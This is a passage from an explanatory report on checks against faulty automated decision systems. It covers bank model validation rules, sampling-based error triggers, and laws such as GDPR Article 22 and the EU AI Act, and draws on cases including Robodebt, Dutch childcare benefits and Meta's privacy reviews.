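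Auditors and front-line staff often have good information but no power to stop a system from being used. Directors almost always have that power, but they depend on executives to tell them what is happening. A warning is therefore much more likely to work if it can reach the board without passing through the executives responsible for the system.

### Lawyers and risk teams

In-house lawyers know the law better than the managers they advise, but managers usually decide what to ask them, what facts to give them and who sees the answer. Robodebt officials withheld some legal advice and left some in draft. Lawyers helped to end income averaging only after a recipient had gone to court.

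An organisation can make legal advice harder to suppress by requiring a signed opinion before it automates decisions about people's money or rights, and by sending that opinion to the board. The advice could still be wrong, because a lawyer whose career depends on the executives may write what the executives want to read, as one apparently did during the Ombudsman's inquiry into Robodebt.

Risk and compliance teams often have more power to stop a decision. Meta's risk assessors could withhold approval from a product, but senior management changed that rule and then cut the staff. Meta had a legal duty to review products under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but Radical Compliance observes that the teams it cut appear to have been responsible for complying with that settlement.

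### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

Internal auditors can look for problems nobody has asked them to investigate, but they cannot make anyone act on what they find. For that reason, a correct warning from Services Australia's auditors in 2019 did not by itself end the pension error.

A board can partly make up for this by giving each serious finding a deadline and an owner, and by having the auditors, not the owner, check whether the problem has been fixed. Hodge (2026) reports in *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors* that audit findings can also reduce leaders' confidence in AI. But an audit plan that covers AI once every three years is of little use for a system that changes every few months.

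A *whistleblowing channel* lets staff report wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command. Staff who handle individual cases may see an error long before it appears in any statistics, and they can report it without permission. Colleen Taylor reported problems with Robodebt, but everyone she wrote to worked for the department that ran the scheme.

Her reports would have had a better chance if they had gone to someone who was not responsible for the system, such as the chair of an audit committee, and who had to examine the files and reply in writing. Such a person will also receive mistaken and malicious complaints. But a complaint about an automated rule is often easy to check, because an investigator can pull 50 cases and see whether the same thing happened in each.

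### Boards

Directors can stop a project and dismiss the executive who proposed it, so a board has the most power of any internal check. But it may have little independent information. The board overseeing HMRC's travel-data project heard that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. If the board saw only the success rate, it could not have known how much of that success came from the payroll check.

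Directors can avoid this problem without understanding how a model works. They can ask who measured its error rate, on which cases, and which human checks were operating at the time. They can also ask to hear from the reviewers without the project's managers in the room.

A board's independence depends on who appoints its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so directors who oppose him can lose their seats. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order tried to limit his power over privacy by requiring an independent board committee whose members only a supermajority of directors can remove. The order also requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. A regulator can make an internal check harder to disable, but it cannot ensure that the committee asks good questions.

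### Effective challenge at banks

American banks are the most developed example of internal checks on automated decisions because they have had detailed advice on checking models since 2011. They use models to approve loans, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. The advice is in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

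SR 11-7 attributes model risk to errors in a model or to people using a sound model for something it cannot do. Robodebt's income averaging is an example of the second cause, because the calculation was correct but officials used it for a purpose it could not serve.

The regulators' main remedy was *effective challenge*, critical review by people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

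- **Incentives.** The reviewers should generally not have built the model or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Banks can also judge and pay them by the quality of their criticism.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to test the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how people will use it.
- **Influence.** They need formal authority, sufficient rank and support from senior managers.

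A bank can write the first two conditions into job descriptions, but influence is harder to guarantee in writing. The regulators suggested looking for a record of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. This test is useful outside banking too. If a review team has approved 200 systems in a row without changing any, either the systems needed no changes or the team has no influence. Zillow's pricing analysts would have failed this test if, as shareholders allege, managers kept bidding above their recommendations.

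SR 11-7 also explains why a bank cannot rely only on a model's users to challenge it. Users are less likely to object to results that benefit them, and may think the risk is low just because the results look favourable. Robodebt's managers had this problem when false debts counted as savings, as did Zillow's when rising prices made its purchases look profitable.

### How validation works

*Validation* means testing whether a model performs as intended. Suppose a bank wants to use a model that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting. Under SR 11-7, validation has three main parts.

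The validators begin with the model's *conceptual soundness*. They examine its assumptions, compare its method with alternatives and check whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs to see how the results change. If a $100 difference in income moves a borrower from very safe to very risky, the model is probably unstable. They try extreme values to find out where the model stops working.

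If validators find significant faults in a model, the bank should fix them before using it, or use it only under tight limits. If the faults are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Validators at a bank that follows these rules can therefore stop a decision, which internal auditors usually cannot do.

Once the model is in use, the bank carries out *ongoing monitoring*. Staff check that the data feeds still work and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the results with those of another model, although two models can agree and both be wrong. They also record *overrides*, in which an employee rejects the model's answer, and check whether the employee was right. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggest that the model needs more work. The director of the invented agency had no such record when she removed her reviewers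 without asking how many decisions they corrected.

Finally, *outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave 5,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2 per cent, so the bank expected 100 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance alone would usually produce between about 80 and 120. If 150 borrowers default, the bank needs to find out why. The analysis should cover a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Testing on data they set aside during development is no substitute. Since defaults can take years, the bank also needs early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments.

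SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. It applied the same principles to models bought from vendors, which banks should test against their own results. Internal audit checks whether the validators are doing their job, without repeating their work.

Managers could allow a model to be used before it was fully validated, but SR 11-7 called for controls on these exceptions, such as a deadline. Without a deadline, a temporary exception can easily last for as long as the model is in use.

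### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, US regulators withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. But it is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under existing regulations on the status of guidance, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review or an analysis of overrides, and no longer advises giving control staff authority to restrict a model's use. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need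 can justify using it before validation.

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", while the new guidance refers to adverse *financial* consequences. A model that refuses loans to reliable borrowers may harm them far more than it harms the bank. Lending laws still protect those borrowers, but the bank's model validators now have less reason to assess that harm.

The new guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. SR 11-7's broader definition would probably have covered a method like income averaging. A bank that invented the same formula today could reasonably conclude that the guidance did not apply, even if it used the formula to decide hundreds of thousands of cases.

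Generative AI, which includes language models, is outside its scope, as are AI agents. The regulators excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks' use of them is still subject to general expectations about risk management. The regulators also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. The framework assesses risk mainly by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight, and much less by how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This principle is sensible,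 and it covers some of the simple systems that the April guidance leaves out.

The OCC's framework distinguishes human approval before an action from monitoring by someone who has the authority and practical ability to intervene. It suggests monitoring rare failures as well as average performance. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Most of the framework's advice describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

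Validators may also find it harder to win arguments by warning of official criticism. In August the OCC (2026) revised its enforcement policies to prioritize material financial risks and substantive breaches of law over concerns about policies, process and documentation. A rule it issued with the FDIC sets a higher threshold for formal criticism, and *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes this as giving banks more responsibility for managing the remaining risks. The change is defensible because validators who spend their days documenting trivial models have less time for dangerous ones. But missing paperwork can also be the first sign, long before any losses, that nobody has tested a model.

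State officials are taking a different approach. Their agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that a group of attorneys general has urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

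### Do the rules prevent failures?

It is hard to show that rules like SR 11-7 reduce losses, because banks with good validators probably have better managers too, and nobody sees the losses that a rejected model would have caused. Regulators based SR 11-7 on supervisory and industry experience, and neither it nor its replacement gives figures comparing banks that validate their models well with banks that do not.

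The best-known failure under SR 11-7 came soon after regulators issued it. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a new model for measuring the risk of the bank's investment office, and the measured risk fell by about half. The office's derivatives trades lost about $6 billion that year. A task force of the bank's managers later found that the model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the risk. The validators had also faced pressure to finish quickly, and the task force thought this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

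The trades caused the losses, and traders might have made those trades whatever the model showed. Still, JPMorgan had skilled validators with formal power to reject a model, and they approved a bad one when the business was in a hurry. A validation rule evidently gives limited protection if validators cannot resist that pressure.

EY's survey is somewhat better evidence that formal reviews change decisions, though EY sells such reviews. Researchers may learn more from the 2026 guidance by comparing banks just above and just below $30 billion. But the guidance binds neither group, so any difference may be small.

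### Conditions for removing a review

Leaders can usually abolish an internal check, but an organisation can require them to do so openly and to base the decision on evidence. The hypothetical agency, which makes a million decisions a year and has a break-even error rate of 0.83 per cent, could set four conditions for abolishing a check.

The agency should write down the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the test results. The Federal Reserve similarly asked banks in SR 11-7 to set standards for acceptable errors. The agency might require 95 per cent confidence that the overall rate is below 0.83 per cent, and also that no known group of claimants has a rate above 3 per cent. Without a written threshold, the director can decide after the test that whatever rate the system achieved is good enough. Meta set a threshold of sorts when it promised to use new moderation systems only once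 they outperformed its existing methods, but it judged the results itself.

The agency should then run a *shadow period*, during which reviewers still decide each case while staff record what the system would have decided alone. Experts recheck a random sample, including cases where the reviewer and the system agreed, since both may have been wrong. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, about 2,200 rechecks give a better-than-even chance of passing the overall test. Although the agency makes that many decisions in a day, the shadow period should be long enough to include difficult times, such as the end of the tax year or a change in the law. Zillow's experience in a rising market shows that results from a favourable period can be misleading.

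Someone who does not gain from the result should decide whether to remove a review. A director with a savings target has a reason to remove it, while the head of the review team has a reason to keep it. A board committee could decide instead, after reading a short statement of the measured error rate, who measured it and whose losses the calculation includes. At HMRC, requiring a signature would at least have made someone ask what the payroll check was catching before staff moved it.

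The last condition is that the review resumes if errors rise above a set limit, unless the committee votes in writing to keep it off. Unlike approval by default, this rule restores the review when nobody acts, so a leader who wants to ignore bad results has to put her name to that decision.

### Checking 1 per cent of a million decisions

The trigger depends on a reliable count of errors, which the agency can get by rechecking a random 1 per cent of decisions, or 10,000 a year (about 833 a month). If an expert recheck costs $40, the sample costs $400,000 a year. If the error rate really is 0.5 per cent, removing the full review saves $1.6 million a year, so the sample uses a quarter of the saving.

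Suppose that the agency restores the full review whenever experts find 12 or more errors in a month's sample, and that the experts catch every error in the cases they recheck.

| True error rate | Errors expected in a month's sample | Chance of finding 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 4 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.83 per cent (break-even) | 7 | 5 per cent |
| 1.5 per cent | 12.5 | 59 per cent |
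| 3 per cent | 25 | 99.9 per cent |

The trigger almost never causes a false alarm while the system is working well, and it almost always detects an error rate of 3 per cent within a month. A rate of 1.5 per cent might take longer to detect, but the trigger has a 93 per cent chance of detecting it within three months. Operating without the full review at an error rate of 3 per cent costs the agency about $870,000 a month more than it saves. A year's sampling therefore pays for itself if it shortens one such failure by about two weeks.

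A trigger based on total errors can miss a serious problem in a small group. If 2 per cent of claims involve foreign pensions and the system gets 40 per cent of those wrong, but only 0.5 per cent of the others, the monthly sample will contain about 11 errors on average, just below the trigger. The agency should set a separate limit for each group it can identify. It should also choose the sample at random, because a sample of cases in which the software reports low confidence will miss errors in cases where it reports high confidence.

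Rechecking the sample also requires staff. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be deliberate, with designated, trained staff. At an hour each, 10,000 rechecks would occupy about six full-time employees. A full review at six minutes per decision would need about 60. If the agency has dismissed the other 54, it cannot restore the full review the day after the trigger. HMRC had this problem when it needed experienced staff who were unavailable. The six who remain can train others and start with the riskiest claims, but the agency should decide in advance which automated decisions it will pause in the meantime.

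### Does this slow useful automation?

Managers can fairly object that these conditions delay improvements. A three-month shadow period postpones $400,000 of the agency's savings, which seems modest when a mistake could cost $10.4 million a year. But if waiting for a reviewer costs each claimant $10, the 250,000 people who apply during those three months lose another $2.5 million. That makes a long shadow period for every claim hard to justify. The agency could instead stop reviewing a randomly chosen half of ordinary claims after a few weeks and compare the two halves.

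The conditions also apply only to removing the review. The agency can start using a more accurate system and keep the reviewers while it gathers evidence, so most claimants benefit from the better decisions immediately. This answer is weaker where reviewers often overturn correct decisions, because keeping them makes some results worse.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. If a vendor replaces its language model every few months, a validation that takes half a year will be out of date by the time it is finished. The agency can keep a set of difficult cases, test every new version on them before release, and use the monthly sample to catch problems those cases miss.

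## Outside checks: courts, regulators, unions, the press and the law

An *outside check* is an oversight mechanism that an organisation's leaders cannot switch off, such as a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Outside checks therefore do well on the first of the four questions about whether a check can survive confident leaders. They often do badly on the second question, which is about information, because outsiders usually hear of a problem later than staff do, and sometimes only from the managers responsible for it.

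Outside checks also vary in how independent they are. METR could review Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic allowed it to. Governments set ombudsmen's budgets and decide which tribunal members to reappoint, though they can't close the courts.

### What outsiders can find out and compel

| Check | Main source of information | What it can compel | Time taken in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
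| Court | Evidence from both sides | Documents, testimony, payment, an end to an unlawful practice | Robodebt: under a year from the 2019 court cases to the end of averaging |
| Privacy regulator | Complaints, the organisation's answers, inspections | Documents, access to offices, fines | Dutch benefits: over four years from the first false answers to the fine |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and the agency's files | Documents, but seldom a change in practice | Robodebt: three months to a report that missed the legal problem |
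| Public inquiry | Compelled documents and sworn testimony | Evidence, but not the adoption of its advice | Robodebt: reported almost four years after averaging ended |
| Union | Its members | A tribunal hearing, in some disputes | Commonwealth Bank: about a month |
| Press | Leaks, victims and court files | Nothing | Robodebt: almost three years from the first wave of stories to the end of averaging |

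The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt could demand documents, but he relied on the departments to explain how the scheme worked, and they misled him. He could have relied on them less by picking 50 debts at random and asking the employers for pay records. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, the chance of finding no errors would have been about 0.5%. The Dutch data protection authority also received false answers, but its investigators later visited the Benefits department, whose head then corrected the answers.

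Courts have the strongest powers, but they have to wait for somebody to sue. The average Robodebt refund was A$1,960, much less than a lawyer would charge to take a case to the Federal Court. When someone does sue, judges may defer to the agency, as the Dutch Council of State did for years. This can leave victims worse off than if nobody had sued, because the agency can then cite the ruling against them.

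An organisation can also settle a case to prevent a ruling. Suppose an agency is claiming A$2,000 from each of 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 sues. It can give up A$200,000 by cancelling those 100 debts and keep pursuing almost A$200 million from everyone else. Human Services tried this with Masterton by recalculating her debt as zero, but her case also prompted it to consult the Solicitor-General, whose advice undermined the whole method. A class action makes this tactic more expensive because the organisation has to settle with everyone in the class.

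Journalists cannot compel anyone to answer, but they can tell victims what happened to them. Until ProPublica published Cigna's figures, a patient whose claim was refused could not know how long the doctor had spent on it. Lawsuits followed the publication.

### The union's challenge to Commonwealth Bank

The Finance Sector Union had better information than most outsiders because its members answered the bank's telephones and could see that calls were rising. According to the union, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

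Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The rise in calls therefore weakened the bank's legal position as well as its business case. The bank withdrew the 45 cuts about a month after announcing them, before a hearing set for 25 August 2025. As a result, the tribunal never ruled on what evidence an employer needs before it cuts jobs because of AI.

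In a media release, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union recognised how limited this victory was. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank that year, including 172 technology jobs in the latest round. The bank said over 500 of those affected had moved to other roles. The union is trying to negotiate a better redundancy process. If the bank had to share its workload figures before cutting jobs, staff could challenge a bad forecast without going to a tribunal.

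A union exists to protect its members, so it may also oppose job cuts that the break-even rule would justify. Its interests match customers' interests only when the jobs at risk include catching mistakes. Even then, it can do little for workers it does not represent.

### The FTC's order on Meta

After violating an earlier privacy order, Meta agreed in 2019 to pay a record $5 billion fine in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

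The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it, and to document its decisions. Named compliance officers run the privacy programme, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying. The independent assessor who audits Meta under the order must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what management says. A similar rule would have helped the Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt.

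Neither the FTC nor a court has publicly ruled on whether Meta's automated reviews satisfy the order. The order sets out what a review must cover and record, but does not appear to require a person to carry out each one. An automated system that identifies the risks, sets safeguards and keeps a record could therefore comply. Such a system would be much harder to defend if it regularly missed risks, because the order also requires safeguards that work.

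In a June 2025 post cited by CPO Magazine, Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, said that an internal tool flags the legal and policy requirements for a product and does not make decisions about risk. The documents NPR obtained, however, describe an "instant decision" for most projects. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software only applies rules that people wrote, but then nobody may have considered whether those rules suit a particular product.

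The assessor could test this by having privacy experts redo a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the original result. If they found no missed risks in 200 approvals, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that the software misses a serious risk in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all automated approvals. In May 2023 the FTC cited gaps an assessor had found in Meta's privacy programme when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, which Meta opposed.

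### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Some laws require human involvement before anyone has complained. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

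An organisation might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. It had calculated a loan applicant's score, but a bank had refused her the loan.

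The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This depended on a finding that a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their right to an explanation. A bank cannot explain a score if it doesn't know how the agency calculated it, and the agency would have no duty to explain if producing the score did not count as a decision.

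According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. That matters because few people know how an organisation reached a decision about them. But the ruling came more than two years after the German court asked for guidance.

It is still unclear how heavily a lender can rely on a score before Article 22 applies. If loan officers agree with a score in 98 of 100 cases, they may be approving cases unread or carefully checking a score that is right 98 per cent of the time. The agreement rate alone can't show which, but planting errors and counting how many the officers catch could.

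Article 22 might not have helped the Dutch parents much, even under this interpretation. Officials saw neither the model's score nor the reasons for it, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on the score when they ordered a parent to repay. The data protection authority fined the government over its use of nationality data, not for a lack of human review.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, then drafted a version that keeps the "right not to be subject" wording. The Commission had also proposed a sentence in the law stating that an automated decision can be "necessary"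 for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council moved that sentence to a non-binding explanatory passage, which Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, regards as a loss. The Council was still working on its draft in June 2026, and the original Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a replacement.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

Article 22 gives little detail on what a human reviewer must be able to do. The EU AI Act is more specific about "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's eligibility for benefits, their creditworthiness or their job applications.

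Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

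These duties cover most of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but they do not set a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. If a regulator argued that a reviewer with ten seconds per claim lacks the necessary support, the deployer could reply that the Act sets no minimum time.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to cover the listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them. National authorities have had their enforcement powers since August 2026, but for now they can enforce only other parts of the Act.

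The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 as long as it does not change the design significantly, which gives it a reason not to improve the system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

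The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt either. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and income averaging was such a rule. The Dutch risk model learned from past cases, so it would be much more likely to count as AI.

### Britain loosens its rules and Australia plans some

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations that automate significant decisions must tell people about them, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention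 if they ask. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The new rules cover decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* notes that ministers can define that term in secondary legislation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, has drafted guidance on the new rules. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

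Review on request helps by directing reviewers to cases where someone already thinks there is a mistake, but it depends on people asking. In the earlier example of an agency that makes 30,000 errors a year, if 5 per cent of the people affected ask for a review and all of them get the right answer, 28,500 errors remain. When reviewers checked every decision and caught 60 per cent of the errors, 12,000 remained. Review on request costs far less, so it may still be the better choice where errors do little harm.

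Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider one. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and summarised it in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

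Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. *No more Robodebt*, an article in The Medical Republic, reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website.

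The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises officials who prepare Australian legislation that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. If a proposal needs such authority, they must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. This could bring in lawyers from outside the department that wants the system. The requirement might not have stopped Robodebt, because officials told Cabinet that the scheme needed no legislation.

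| Provision | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Do not make it unless an exception applies; provide safeguards | In force since 2018; replacement proposed |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Providing a high-risk AI system | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
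| EU AI Act Article 26 | Using a high-risk AI system | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Same dates; existing public-sector systems have until August 2030 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform people, let them contest it and provide human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
| Australian framework | Automated decisions by federal agencies | Not yet settled | In development; Chaney's bill is separate |

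### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the available research that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. The policies then provide "a false sense of security", which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

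An invented example shows how a requirement for human review could make results worse. A regulator allows a system only if fewer than 1.5 per cent of its final decisions are wrong. An agency's system has an error rate of 3 per cent, so the regulator would reject it without human review. The agency promises that people will review every decision, and the regulator assumes they will catch 60 per cent of the errors, leaving 1.2 per cent. It approves the system, but the reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the errors, so 2.7 per cent of final decisions are wrong.

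Cigna's batches of signed refusals fit Green's argument well, because state laws ensured that a doctor was involved but not that the doctor read the patient's records.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas under most current rules somebody else has to show that the oversight is failing.

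### Replies to Green and newer evidence

Green's claim about human ability is too broad for some tasks. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people improved on the AI's results when they were already better at the task than the AI. This objection applies less to his remedy, because an agency with skilled reviewers should be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

Human involvement can also serve purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision and treating the people affected with dignity. A claimant may value explaining her case to someone even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. The professors say lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person is for, but a reviewer who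 is there to listen needs different training from one who is there to find mistakes.

Democratic approval also has weaknesses. The Dutch parliament and press were demanding tougher action on fraud in 2013, so the public might well have voted for the risk model. Robodebt did go to a Cabinet committee, but the proposal was misleading. Green's process would probably have done better than that committee, because welfare groups could have read the plan and asked how the software would treat someone who had worked for half the year. But it would take time, and claimants might have to put up with a slower, less accurate manual process in the meantime.

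Most of the newer evidence supports Green's concern. Shaw and Nave found in 2026 that people often adopted an AI's wrong answers, and that paying them for accuracy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. But their participants were solving puzzles and had neither the training nor the authority that Article 26 requires. Green now puts more emphasis on working conditions. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that human overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. An employer can fix an excessive workload more easily than a human tendency to trust machines.

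A commentary in FedScoop, an American news site about government technology, similarly warns that human reviews of AI in US agencies can be nominal.

Lawmakers could adopt the best part of Green's proposal without abandoning their current rules. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act provide for European Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Those guidelines could advise deployers to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch before counting the review as a safeguard, and to repeat the test when the system changes. Guidelines are not binding, but a regulator could ask any organisation that ignored them how it knew its reviewers were catching errors.

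### How long the warnings took to work

| Case | First known internal warning | What forced a change | Years between | Who bore the loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014: government lawyers | Federal Court cases, November 2019 | About 5 | Welfare recipients |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013: officials who called full repayment very severe | Council of State ruling, October 2019, amid pressure from the press and parliament | About 6 | Parents and children |
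| Michigan's MiDAS | None known | Unclear; the agency ended computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 | About 2 from launch | Unemployed people |
| HMRC's travel data | None known, though the pilot had shown many false matches | Public complaints, autumn 2025 | Less than 1 from launch | Families who lost Child Benefit payments |
| Cigna's PxDx | 2014: a presentation that warned of customers' reactions | Nothing yet; trial due in November 2027 | 12 so far | Patients |
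| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Staff objections, first date unknown | Nothing yet; lawsuit continuing | Unknown | Patients and their families |
| Zillow Offers | 2021: pricing analysts, according to shareholders | Financial losses, November 2021 | Less than 1 | Shareholders and employees |
| Commonwealth Bank | July 2025: staff who saw calls rising | Union dispute, August 2025 | About a month | Call centre staff |
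| Meta's Project OT | March 2026: infrastructure teams | Zuckerberg's own decision, May 2026, for unknown reasons | About 2 months | Employees, and perhaps users |

Change came quickly at Zillow, which was losing its own money, and at Commonwealth Bank, where the people affected already had a union. It took much longer where the losses fell on welfare recipients, parents or patients, and two of those cases are still in court. HMRC is an exception, as the families it harmed got a response within months. A family notices at once when a regular payment stops, and thousands of families lost theirs in the same few weeks. A patient who receives a single refusal can't tell from it that others have been refused too.

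These cases are a poor guide to how often internal checks fail, because mistakes that organisations stop internally rarely become public. Suppose 100 organisations plan to remove a review they need, and internal checks stop 90 of them. Journalists and courts will see only the other ten. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that internal checks never work, although they worked 90 per cent of the time.

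The table probably makes outside checks, too, look more effective than they are, because it leaves out harmful systems that no outsider has discovered. Its dates are more reliable for governments than for companies. A public inquiry found the early legal warnings about Robodebt, but nobody with similar powers has searched the files of most of the companies.

Services Australia rejected a replacement pension calculator after a 2022 pilot. A success like this can easily go unnoticed. No pensioner received a wrong payment from the calculator, so there was nothing to sue over and no scandal to report. The public can read about the decision because auditors mentioned it in their review of the age pension.
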